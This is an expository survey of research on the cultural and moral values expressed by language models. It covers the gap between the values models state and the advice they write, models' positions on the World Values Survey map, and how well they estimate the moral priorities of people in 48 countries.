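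Answers that barely vary can reveal little structure of any kind, so the small second term does not prove that the models share the human structure. The large first term may also partly reflect a different intercept, if assistants habitually give warm, positive replies. Still, the result makes it hard to treat an assistant's own answers as a sample of human opinion. A developer who wanted the priorities of a particular group would have to ask the model about that group, or survey the group itself.

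### Whether models act on the values they state

People's values predict their behaviour, though imperfectly. Shen and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). They asked each model whether it was inclined towards each of Schwartz's values in a given situation, then had it choose between actions. The models' choices often departed from the values they had stated. Shen and colleagues note that their design may be too simple, because it used preset scenarios, a yes-or-no measure of each value and a forced choice of action.

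Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, replaced the forced choice with written advice. They prepared 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance, and removed any explicit mention of values. They first asked the model whether advice to this person should encourage each of the ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. In a separate task, the model wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning. A second model then labeled which values the advice encouraged or discouraged.

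If the user were a nurse who wanted to leave a secure job and sail round the world, the model might say that advice should encourage both self-direction and security. It might then write three paragraphs about savings, insurance and asking for unpaid leave. The advice would match its statement on security but not on self-direction.

Rakshit and colleagues measured the match with a macro-F1 score. For each of the three labels, an F1 score rewards a model for using the label where it belongs and penalizes it for using the label elsewhere, and the macro-F1 is the average of the three. A perfect match scores 1. These results come from the same 500 situations for all four models:

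| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The advice matched the stated values only slightly better than chance. Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it was more likely to keep security and universalism. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training may teach models to keep socially acceptable values in their final answers and drop the more self-interested ones.

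The true gap is probably smaller than these scores imply. The model that judged the advice agreed only moderately with human readers (a kappa of about 0.62), so even a perfectly consistent adviser would have scored below 1. The scoring also treats silence about a value as neutrality, so a short reply about one value will contradict a statement that endorsed six. The mismatch looks milder on a second measure, which counts how far apart the statement and the advice are. GPT-4o averaged 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving one step (from "encourage" to "neutral", for example) on three or four of the ten values.

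Experiments that change a model's activations give more direct evidence that values can influence what it does. Han and colleagues strengthened the power direction in a Qwen model and tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from text adventure games. The model sought power more and committed more ethical violations, while strengthening the benevolence direction reduced both. The power direction therefore affects more than how the model talks about power. But the experiment does not show how much power as a value influences the model's behavior when its activations are left unchanged.

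A model's activations can thus form a circle even when its advice ignores the values it has just endorsed. A developer who wants an assistant to respect a user's traditions would learn little from its questionnaire answers and would have to read the advice it gives. Rakshit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tried to reduce this mismatch by having other models check and correct the adviser's work. Correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning that came before it.

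## Where language models fall on the World Values Survey

Schwartz's circle looks much the same in most countries, so a model that reproduces it could have learned it from almost any country's text. The World Values Survey is better for finding out whose values a model expresses, because answers to it differ so much between countries. Since 1981, its interviewers have asked representative samples in about 100 countries about religion, family, work, politics and trust. One question is whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Researchers can put the same questions to a model without naming a country and see which country's answers are closest to the model's.

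### Two axes from ten questions

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten questions from the survey to map countries along two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize well-being, tolerance and trust. It depends mostly on whether people are happy, trust others, have signed a petition, think homosexuality can be justified, and rank free speech and political participation above order and stable prices. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. It depends mostly on how important God is to people, whether they think abortion can be justified, how proud they are of their nationality, whether they want more respect for authority, and whether they want children to learn independence or obedience. Sweden is at the far right of the map, Japan is at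 the top, Italy is near the middle, and many Muslim countries are at the lower left.

To place a model, researchers compare each of its answers with the average answer in the survey, then combine the differences:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad X=1.81\sum_i a_i z_i+0.38,\qquad Y=1.61\sum_i b_i z_i-0.01$$

Here *xᵢ* is the model's answer to question *i*, *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the average and standard deviation of people's answers, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the question's weights on the horizontal and vertical axes. The weights come from an analysis of the human answers, much like the one Cutler and Condon used on adjectives.

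Suppose a model gives the average answer to eight questions and differs on two. It rates the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, where the average is 4, and the importance of God 5, where the average is 8. If both standard deviations are 3, the model is 2 standard deviations above average on homosexuality and 1 below on God. With invented horizontal and vertical weights of 0.3 and 0.1 for homosexuality and 0 and −0.4 for God, the model is at (1.47, 0.96), above and to the right of the average respondent at (0.38, −0.01).

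The map is coarse, since its two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's ten answers. The questions may also measure different things in different places, because signing a petition is easy in Oslo but can be dangerous under a dictatorship. Questions about national pride and signing petitions are a poor fit for a language model, which has no nationality and has never signed a petition.

Comparing a single respondent with a country's average also exaggerates differences. If 60% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted, the country's average shows only moderate trust. A model that must pick one answer and picks the majority's counts as completely trusting. If it gives the majority's answer to every question, it can score as much more extreme than the country's average.

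Inglehart and Welzel explain much of the map by material conditions. They argue that people who grow up without fear of hunger or violence can give more weight to freedom and self-expression. A universalist can accept this as people with the same motives responding to different circumstances. A particularist would point out that countries also cluster by religion and history, with Protestant Europe in one region and the Confucian societies in another.

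### What the correlation of −0.70 relates

In *Which Humans?*, an early study, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used far more of the survey than the ten map questions. They asked OpenAI's GPT each question 1,000 times so that its answers could vary, as people's answers do within a country. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT's answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. A cluster analysis, which groups respondents by the similarity of their answers, put GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

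The study's best-known result is a correlation of −0.70. The abstract attaches it to cognitive tasks, but it comes from the survey answers, in two steps:

1. For each country, Atari and colleagues correlated the average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables. This gives one number per country for how closely GPT's pattern of answers follows that country's.
2. They then correlated these numbers with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 countries.

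GPT's answers match people's answers less closely in countries that are culturally further from the United States. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in the match (0.70² = 0.49).

American culture may not explain the result, because the match correlated even more strongly with the UN's Human Development Index and with income per person (0.85 for both). GPT may have learned the outlook of rich, educated people with internet access, of whom Americans are only one group. GPT was also not a typical Western respondent. In a further analysis, it resembled Western countries on the two main dimensions of the data but was an outlier among all the countries on the next two.

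Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a test of thinking style. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category, or hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair by category. GPT's answers to 20 such triads were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", GPT mostly listed personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working. People in less WEIRD societies more often describe themselves by their family ties and social roles.

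### Ten models on the map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023, updated 2024) placed five GPT models on Inglehart and Welzel's map alongside 107 countries and territories. Each model was asked the ten questions in English and gave its most likely answer. All five leaned strongly towards self-expression. On the map, GPT-4o was a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, while GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. The models differed more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional.

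These answers may not reflect the models' own values, because Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being" or a near-synonym such as "a typical person". Read literally, the task is to describe humanity, and most people do not live in places like Finland. A model could give Finnish answers because its own values lean that way or because it misjudges the average person. GPT's "I am…" sentences suggest that misjudgment is at least part of the explanation.

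In a second round, the instruction described someone born and living in a particular country. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated both rounds, with slightly different wording, on five models whose weights anyone can download. All five are from American companies, and they too clustered on the self-expression side. The table gives each model's average distance from the countries on the map.

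| Model | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 |

GPT-4o is only 0.20 from Finland, so Finland's own average distance from the countries on the map must be between 2.22 and 2.62. A large figure in the first column therefore shows that a model is far from most countries, as Finland is, but not that its answers are unlike those of every human society. The column also gives no sign that newer models are closer to the world as a whole.

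Naming the country helped on average, and helped most where the model's default answers were furthest from the country's own. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model had learned a good deal about Jordanian opinion, and ignorance alone doesn't explain its default answers. But for between 19% and 29% of countries, depending on the model, naming the country didn't help or made the match worse. When GPT-4o answered as a Finn, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to portray some of the countries it resembles by default. One possible reason is that it exaggerates common views. If most Finns say that God matters little to them, a model playing a Finn may say so every time.

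Eren and colleagues also used software to search for better instructions. The software tried different wordings on 80% of the countries and kept the one that brought the model closest to the survey. The researchers tested that wording on the remaining countries. With the best search method, Llama 4's average distance from the survey fell from 2.01 to 0.82, while Llama 3.3 did worse than with the simple instruction. Since the chosen wording also worked for countries not used to choose it, the search must have drawn out knowledge that Llama 4 already had.

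### Twenty-five models in 2026

In June 2026, *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 models from American, Chinese and European developers and published a map of the results under the title "Godless hippies". Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that every model except Talkie, which was trained only on text published before 1931, was in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further towards self-expression than Sweden. No model reflected the values of Latin American or African countries. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that the GPT models were more secular than Japan and that a DeepSeek model was the most secular.

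These positions, more extreme than any country's, agree with the much larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Some of the distance could come from comparing one respondent with an average. Sweden's position is an average, and many Swedes are presumably further out than either Gemini or Qwen.

A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its place on the map. In *AI Worldviews*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) read positions off the magazine's chart and found Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash side by side, although one is American and the other Chinese. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were also close together. Yet DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same laboratory, were at opposite ends of the secular axis. Il Post reports that Chinese models also differed on American political questions. Most gave progressive answers on abortion, gay marriage and gun control, but DeepSeek V3.2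 was notably conservative.

An earlier study with a different questionnaire also found little sign that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025; Brown is the data scientist Donald Brown, not the anthropologist) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two from DeepSeek. It used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. By default, most of the models gave answers closest to those of the United States. When asked to answer as people from particular countries would, the models had trouble with China and Japan.

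### Training text or later training

The training text is lopsided. More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, and Tunguz notes that English makes up 46% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, most of them from Europe and North America and very few from Africa or South America. Atari and colleagues call the likely result "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but they suspect that the people whose feedback developers use in post-training also contribute, and *The Economist* points to post-training too.

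*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of what text alone taught an early model. It reports tests of the base GPT-3 model from 2021, before OpenAI applied much post-training, in which the model summarized laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. The summaries often replaced the values of the original. The model described an Australian firearms policy as a threat to liberty, turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into an argument for controlling immigration, and turned a feminist critique by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on traditional gender roles. United Nations documents changed less, perhaps because their drafters had already negotiated wording that many countries could accept.

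Johnson and colleagues chose the texts for their clear values and interpreted the results by hand, so the cases do not show how often such changes happened. GPT-3 also summarized poorly, but random errors would not turn an Australian law into an argument familiar from American gun politics.

The American tone of these summaries is quite different from the progressive tone of today's assistants. In *The Economist*'s test, only Grok 4.2 answered that tighter control of gun purchases could not make the United States safer. If training text gave GPT-3 an American outlook in 2021, something else probably made later models' answers so uniformly liberal.

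In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared models with American opinion polls and found direct evidence that post-training changes which groups a model's answers resemble. The base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income, politically moderate Americans who were Protestant or Catholic. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated, high-income, nonreligious Americans. These models are now old, and the polls covered only one country.

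This difference could explain part of the pattern on the map. The United States leans towards self-expression but is more traditional than most rich countries, so a model trained only on American text should land on the right of the map without being especially secular. American text alone would not explain why GPT-4o sits next to Finland, but post-training that favours liberal, non-religious answers would. Tao and colleagues suggest something similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which was much more secular than GPT-3 and, unlike GPT-3, had been trained on human feedback. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already tuned that version of GPT-3 to follow instructions.

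The horizontal position varies less between developers, which suggests a common cause. This could be web text or the similar aims developers have in post-training. Nearly all of them discourage contempt for minorities, and the question about homosexuality counts directly towards self-expression. Anthropic has drawn some of the principles it trains Claude on from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Tunguz calls a liberal document by construction. To separate the causes, researchers could place several base models on the map along with their post-trained versions.

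Post-training does not always push models in a Western direction, as the results for DeepSeek and Mistral in *Whose Norms?* showed. Developers also don't always get the values they want. The far-right social network Gab presents its model Arya as built on Christian values and conservative principles, but Il Post reports that its answers often favor progressive positions.

If Chinese models have learned mainly from Chinese writing, comparing them with American models should show the effect of the text. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4 with Baidu's ERNIE Bot on 200 test items written for the study, such as whether an employee should put a groundbreaking personal project ahead of the team's deadline. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for acceptance of unequal power, while ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76.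 Each model's scores matched the culture that had supplied most of its text.

This is weak evidence. Fenech-Borg and colleagues name ERNIE Bot in their results, but in their method section they say only that they used a leading Chinese model, and give ERNIE Bot and a rival as examples. They asked each question once, at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run. Some of the questions came from textbooks on cross-cultural management, which the models may have recognized. Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because the two companies do both differently.

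Other studies do find a difference in the same direction. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models prioritize values such as autonomy, while Chinese models prioritize values such as harmony. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, compared ChatGPT with ERNIE Bot and found distinct cultural outlooks. However, *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, cites an evaluation in which models grouped more by how their developers had aligned them than by nationality. The results may conflict partly because "Chinese model" covers a range of systems. Several Chinese developers train on a lot of English text, and a Qwen model that answers in English may draw mostly on English writers.

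Asking one model the same question in several languages is a better way to isolate the effect of the training text, because the model's post-training stays the same. Il Post describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026 that did this in 38 languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. This suggests that the text is a cause, though post-training examples can also differ between languages. It also shows that text can reflect the values of whoever controls the press rather than those of the population.

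### How much survives a change of method

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell question whether results like these describe models at all. Their experiments with leading models contradicted three assumptions: that a model's apparent culture stays the same when only the presentation of the questions changes, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model answer for a given culture. Small choices of method could therefore change an evaluation's conclusion.

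Tao and colleagues averaged over ten versions of their prompt and found no systematic effect of wording. This does little to answer the objection, because the versions differed only in phrases like "average person" and "typical individual", while the answer format and language stayed the same. A better reply is that researchers using quite different methods also found models closest to rich Western countries. Atari and colleagues used 262 variables and sampled each answer many times, and Luther and Brown used a different questionnaire.

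The results are less consistent about which country is nearest. It was the United States or Uruguay in one study and Finland or Sweden in another, although these studies also tested different versions of GPT. Positions on the vertical axis also varied, with successive models from one company moving up and down. The claim that a model "has Finnish values" is therefore much less secure than the claim that it leans towards self-expression.

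The effect of the prompt's language is still unclear. *Faithful or evasive?* cites a study in which one model's scores on Hofstede's dimensions shifted markedly with the language of the prompt. But Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries and languages that asking in the local language does not reliably bring answers closer to local surveys. *The Economist*, Tao's team and Eren's team all asked their questions in English, so their results describe how models answer in English. A user in Amman who writes in Arabic may get different answers, but not necessarily ones closer to Jordanian survey responses.

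Khan and colleagues are right to doubt that a model's views on one issue can be generalized to another. Grok 4.2 was the most conservative model in *The Economist*'s test, yet when the *Washington Post* asked it about American politics, it gave left-wing answers 40% of the time and right-wing ones 33%. Chinese models often follow Beijing on Taiwanese independence while giving answers like those of Western progressives on gay marriage. Either combination would be hard to predict from a model's position on the map.

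Prompting for a particular culture worked on average in every model that Tao's and Eren's teams tested, and seven of Luther and Brown's eight models moved closer to the requested culture. The method is unreliable for any one country, as the Finnish case shows, so a developer could use it as a rough correction but would need to check the result for each country. Two separate questions are how well models estimate other nations' morals and whether developers should correct a lean that consists partly of rights found in international charters.

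Even a stable position on the map would describe only a model's answers to a questionnaire, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that models act on those answers. They worry that an assistant could make its users' emails and posts express more trust in strangers, or more support for gender equality, than the users intend. Testing this would require comparing what people in Jordan write with and without an assistant's help.

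## How well models estimate the morals of 48 countries

An assistant that answers like a Scandinavian may still know what people elsewhere value. GPT-4o came close to Jordan's position on the World Values Survey map when its instructions named Jordan, but it may have learned that position from the many copies of the map online. A less famous questionnaire makes a better test. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) used one to test whether models can describe people's values. The psychologists Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari asked models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer questions about morality, then compared these estimates with the answers of people in those countries.

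### Six moral concerns

The questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory is one of the intermediate accounts, and its supporters argue that each moral concern evolved in response to a recurring social problem.

The original list had five concerns. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* notes that some researchers have proposed adding liberty, honour or ownership. In 2023, Atari and other researchers split fairness into two concerns, because people who want fair pay may mean equal pay or pay that matches the work.

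| Concern | What a high scorer cares about |
|---|---|
| Care | Compassion, and protecting people from harm |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards and punishments that match what people deserve |
| Loyalty | Solidarity with one's own group |
| Authority | Respect for leaders, traditions and social order |
| Purity | Cleanliness, and protecting what is sacred from degradation |

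The revised questionnaire, described in *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, has 36 statements, which people rate on a five-point scale. Zewail's team give two of the purity statements in *Los LLM como ChatGPT suelen priorizar los valores morales occidentales*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. One compares the human body to a temple, and in the other the respondent objects to people swearing as if it didn't matter.

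### People's answers and models' estimates

The science journalist Eric Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the human data came from 90,802 people, and that the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They put the same 36 statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other versions of OpenAI's models, asking each question ten times for each of the 48 countries. That gives 17,280 answers per version, so the total of 103,680 implies six versions. The team ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

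To measure how wrong a model was about a country overall, they calculated the Euclidean distance between its six estimates and the six survey averages:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

Here *mₖ* is the model's estimate for concern *k*, and *hₖ* is the average in the survey. These figures are for an invented country:

| Concern | Survey average | Model's estimate | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
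| Care | 4.1 | 4.3 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| Equality | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Proportionality | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loyalty | 4.4 | 4.0 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Authority | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Purity | 4.3 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

The squared errors add up to 1, so the distance is also 1. Purity contributes almost two-thirds of the total, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. The distance does not show the direction of the errors, but the separate estimates do. They are 0.23 too low on average. The model also ranks care first, though people rank it fourth.

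The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated the concerns of people in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to rate Western nations too high on care and authority, and most nations too low on equality and purity, especially those in less Westernized regions. The gaps between the models' estimates and the real data were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Atari told IT Brief New Zealand that models get the moral values of Americans, Belgians and Germans mostly right and those of Egyptians and Turks quite wrong.

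Zewail's team then tested whether the English wording caused the underestimates. They surveyed 4,666 more people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western people. The team also repeated the comparison with the survey of cooperative morals, which covers 63 countries and 29 languages, and Dolan reports the same pattern. That survey asks about rules such as helping family and returning favours, so the underestimates cannot come only from statements about purity.

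### Errors in the estimates or in the survey

People in some countries agree with statements more readily than people in others. Suppose that people in the invented country rate everything 0.4 higher because of this habit. Removing its effect lowers every survey average by 0.4, so the model's estimates go from 0.23 too low on average to 0.17 too high. This moves the country from the underestimated group to the overestimated group but barely changes the distance (0.92). It does not affect the comparison between concerns, and the model's estimate for care is still a full point too high relative to its estimate for purity.

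The 63-country repeat has the same problem, because that survey also asked people for ratings. The models' task was to estimate people's answers, so a perfectly informed model would predict the rating habit too. But if a model fails to predict it, the cause may be a lack of information about how people answer questionnaires rather than about their morals.

The overestimates and underestimates could also come from a model that treats countries as too similar. Suppose Australians average 3.5 across the six concerns, Nigerians average 4.1, and the model guesses 3.8 for both. It has overestimated the Australians and underestimated the Nigerians. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says that models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". This is true of the model in the example, but it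 would be misleading to call that model prejudiced against Nigerians, because it doesn't rank them below Australians. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the milder interpretation. It had several models answer the same questionnaire for 19 cultural contexts and found that they made cultures look more alike than they are. Larger models were not consistently better.

The online sample is less of a problem for the main conclusion. People who answer surveys online may be better educated and better connected than others in their country. If Moroccans who answer online are also closer to Western opinion than the average Moroccan, a model that leans towards Western values will seem more accurate about Morocco than it is.

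The questionnaire itself may also work better in some countries than in others. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five concerns of the original version did not emerge as separate factors in a study of 27 countries, and that its scores were not comparable between Iran and the United States. The revised version performed better in 19 countries. In Ghana, however, *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* found that answers to statements about the same concern, including purity, were often too inconsistent to meet the usual standard of reliability. It also cites a review that distinguishes nine meanings of purity. If Ghanaian respondents had several of these in mind, their average purity score is a poor standard for judging a model, and a particularist would doubt that it measures a single value.

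### Where the errors come from

Zewail and her colleagues think the most likely cause of the errors is training text that comes mostly from the English-speaking West, but they write in La Nación that nobody has tested this directly. A model that has learned little from Moroccan writers might fill the gap with what it knows about Americans. The errors roughly fit this explanation. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) found that care scores in American and British samples cluster near the top of the scale and purity scores near the bottom. A model that applied this profile to the whole world would underestimate purity in any country where people take it more seriously.

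Atari also says that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. Missing text from countries with less press freedom could explain this, but countries with a free press also tend to be rich and well connected, and they publish a lot in English.

The text that does exist may contain stereotypes. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute analysed more than 20 million answers in which GPT-4o-mini compared countries on questions such as where people are smarter or happier. According to The News International's *Oxford research warns ChatGPT reflects Western worldviews*, low-income countries, mostly in Africa, came near the bottom, and countries with more data ranked higher. Outsiders write much of what a model learns about people who publish little, so the effects of scarce text and stereotypes are hard to separate.

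Models tended to underestimate purity, particularly outside the West. The Western stereotype of the Middle East as devout and tradition-bound does not explain this, since it should have led models to overestimate purity there. A better candidate is what psychologists call valence inaccuracy, people's tendency to credit groups like their own with more good qualities, and other groups with fewer, than they really have. Text by writers with this tendency would lead a model to underestimate all six moral concerns in foreigners, regardless of the stereotypes about them.

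Post-training could cause some of the same errors, as Atari suspects. An assistant trained to be kind may give everyone the same care score it would give itself, and one trained not to generalize about nationalities may give them all similar scores. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) found that most of the recent models it tested gave more weight to care and fairness in their own judgments than a sample of Americans did. American text alone should not make a model give more weight to care than Americans do, so this result suggests that post-training is a cause.

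All the GPT models that Zewail's team named had been through post-training, so the study cannot separate these causes. Comparing Llama's base and post-trained versions might help separate them.

OpenAI has since replaced the GPT models that the team queried in 2024. The team writes that it is still unclear whether newer models, or models trained mainly in other languages, make the same errors. There is some reason to expect improvement, because GPT-4 and its successors came closer to a named country on the World Values Survey map than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had.

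A model can predict the order of people's moral ratings correctly and still get the scores wrong. For example, it might correctly predict that people think theft is worse than rudeness but misestimate how bad they think each one is. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared predictions from GPT-4o and an older model with 940 people's ratings of 60 situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

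### The same questions in other languages

In 2022 Arnav Arora, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Isabelle Augenstein tested whether multilingual models express different cultural values in different languages. They turned questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire into sentences with a missing word, in 13 languages, and compared the words the models filled in with survey results from countries where people speak those languages. The models' answers differed between languages, but the differences matched the surveys only weakly. The models had not been trained as assistants, so post-training cannot explain the weak match.

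A later study, *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024), mapped such differences without using human answers. The researchers compiled 87 values from several theories, including Schwartz's. Models wrote 50 questions about each value, and the researchers kept 4,296 after checking them by hand. They added four paraphrases of each question and translated the questions into 25 languages. They collected about a million question-answer pairs from 15 models and translated them back into English so that the language itself would not reveal the source.

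They then trained a neural network *g* to turn a set of answers into a list of numbers. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are different sets of answers from the same model in the same language, the aim was

$$\max_g I\big(g(X_1);g(X_2)\big)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one list reveals about the other. Because the two sets answer different questions, the network has to find something that stays the same when the topic changes. Cahyawijaya and colleagues take this to be the values. When they plotted the results, each point was one answer, and points lay close together if the network judged their values to be similar.

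They tested the network by using it to identify which model and language each answer came from. Guessing would be right 0.78% of the time. Comparing each answer with its nearest neighbours on the network's lists gave the correct result 20.4% of the time, against 4.0% with the best ordinary embedding. The gap was smaller with another classification method, 18.7% against 11.8%.

So something in the answers varies with the model and the language, even after translation. But the network can use any consistent clue, such as phrases the translator often uses or a model's tendency to refuse certain questions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues also assume that a model has different values in each language. Their map may show that ChatGPT's Chinese answers differ from its English ones, but not that they resemble Chinese people's answers.

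### The morals of fourteen stories

Comparing models' answers with people's own words is more informative, and people can respond more freely to a story than to a questionnaire. Some readers conclude from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper that hard work pays, and others that people with plenty should share it. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and translated each into all 14 languages. For every story in every language, three people living in a region where that language is spoken wrote the moral, for a total of 588 morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models wrote morals for the same summaries, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

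The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the morals were in meaning. For the same story, a moral written by GPT-4o or Gemini was closer to a person's moral than two people's morals were to each other, as one would expect if the models produce something like an average. But each model's morals varied far less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

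People's morals, like the models', barely differed by culture, so the results do not establish that the models have erased cultural differences. The average similarity between people's morals was 0.42 across languages and 0.011 higher within a language, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the variety was between individuals. The models may lack this personal variety as much as cultural variety, but each model wrote only one moral per story and language, so the study did not measure how much a model's morals vary within a language. With only three people per passage and one story per country, the study could also have missed real cultural differences.

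Wu and Piper next had GPT-4o and Gemini label the morals with Schwartz's ten values. The model-written morals overstated values that were already common in the human morals, such as security and benevolence, and understated rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8%. But both sets of labels showed the same values as most overstated, and both showed far fewer morals without a value among the model-written ones. One person's moral for a Korean novel was "Fate takes strange paths", while GPT-4o's morals for the same book were about love and self-sacrifice.

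The neglect of rare values matters because cultures differ mainly in how strongly they endorse less popular values such as power, according to earlier research that Wu and Piper cite. A model that concentrates on common values can therefore sound reasonable everywhere while leaving out much of what makes societies differ.

Users may not notice the omission. In more than 2,100 comparisons, readers slightly preferred morals written by people from their own culture to those written by people from elsewhere, but preferred GPT-4o's morals to both. If developers train an assistant on preferences like these, they will reward it for giving everyone the same agreeable lesson.

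### Shared morals and distinctive ones

Particularists can cite the errors about Morocco and Nigeria as evidence that a model can't estimate one society's morals from information about others. The largest errors are far from the West, as particularists would expect. But the study measures how strongly people hold six concerns that the questionnaire assumes they share, so the model's errors show that it failed to recover priorities, not that Moroccans have a moral concern that Americans lack. Underestimating purity in Morocco is a bigger problem for the view that priorities are universal than for the view that only the concerns are.

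A universalist could reply that the models' poor estimates are evidence about their training, not about people, and look for patterns that hold in every country's answers. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports such patterns among students in 41 cultural groups, who agreed on most of a ranking of who and what deserves moral concern, with family at the top and murderers at the bottom. But only 21 of the groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Students in different cultures are unusually similar to each other, so the agreement may be weaker among older people.

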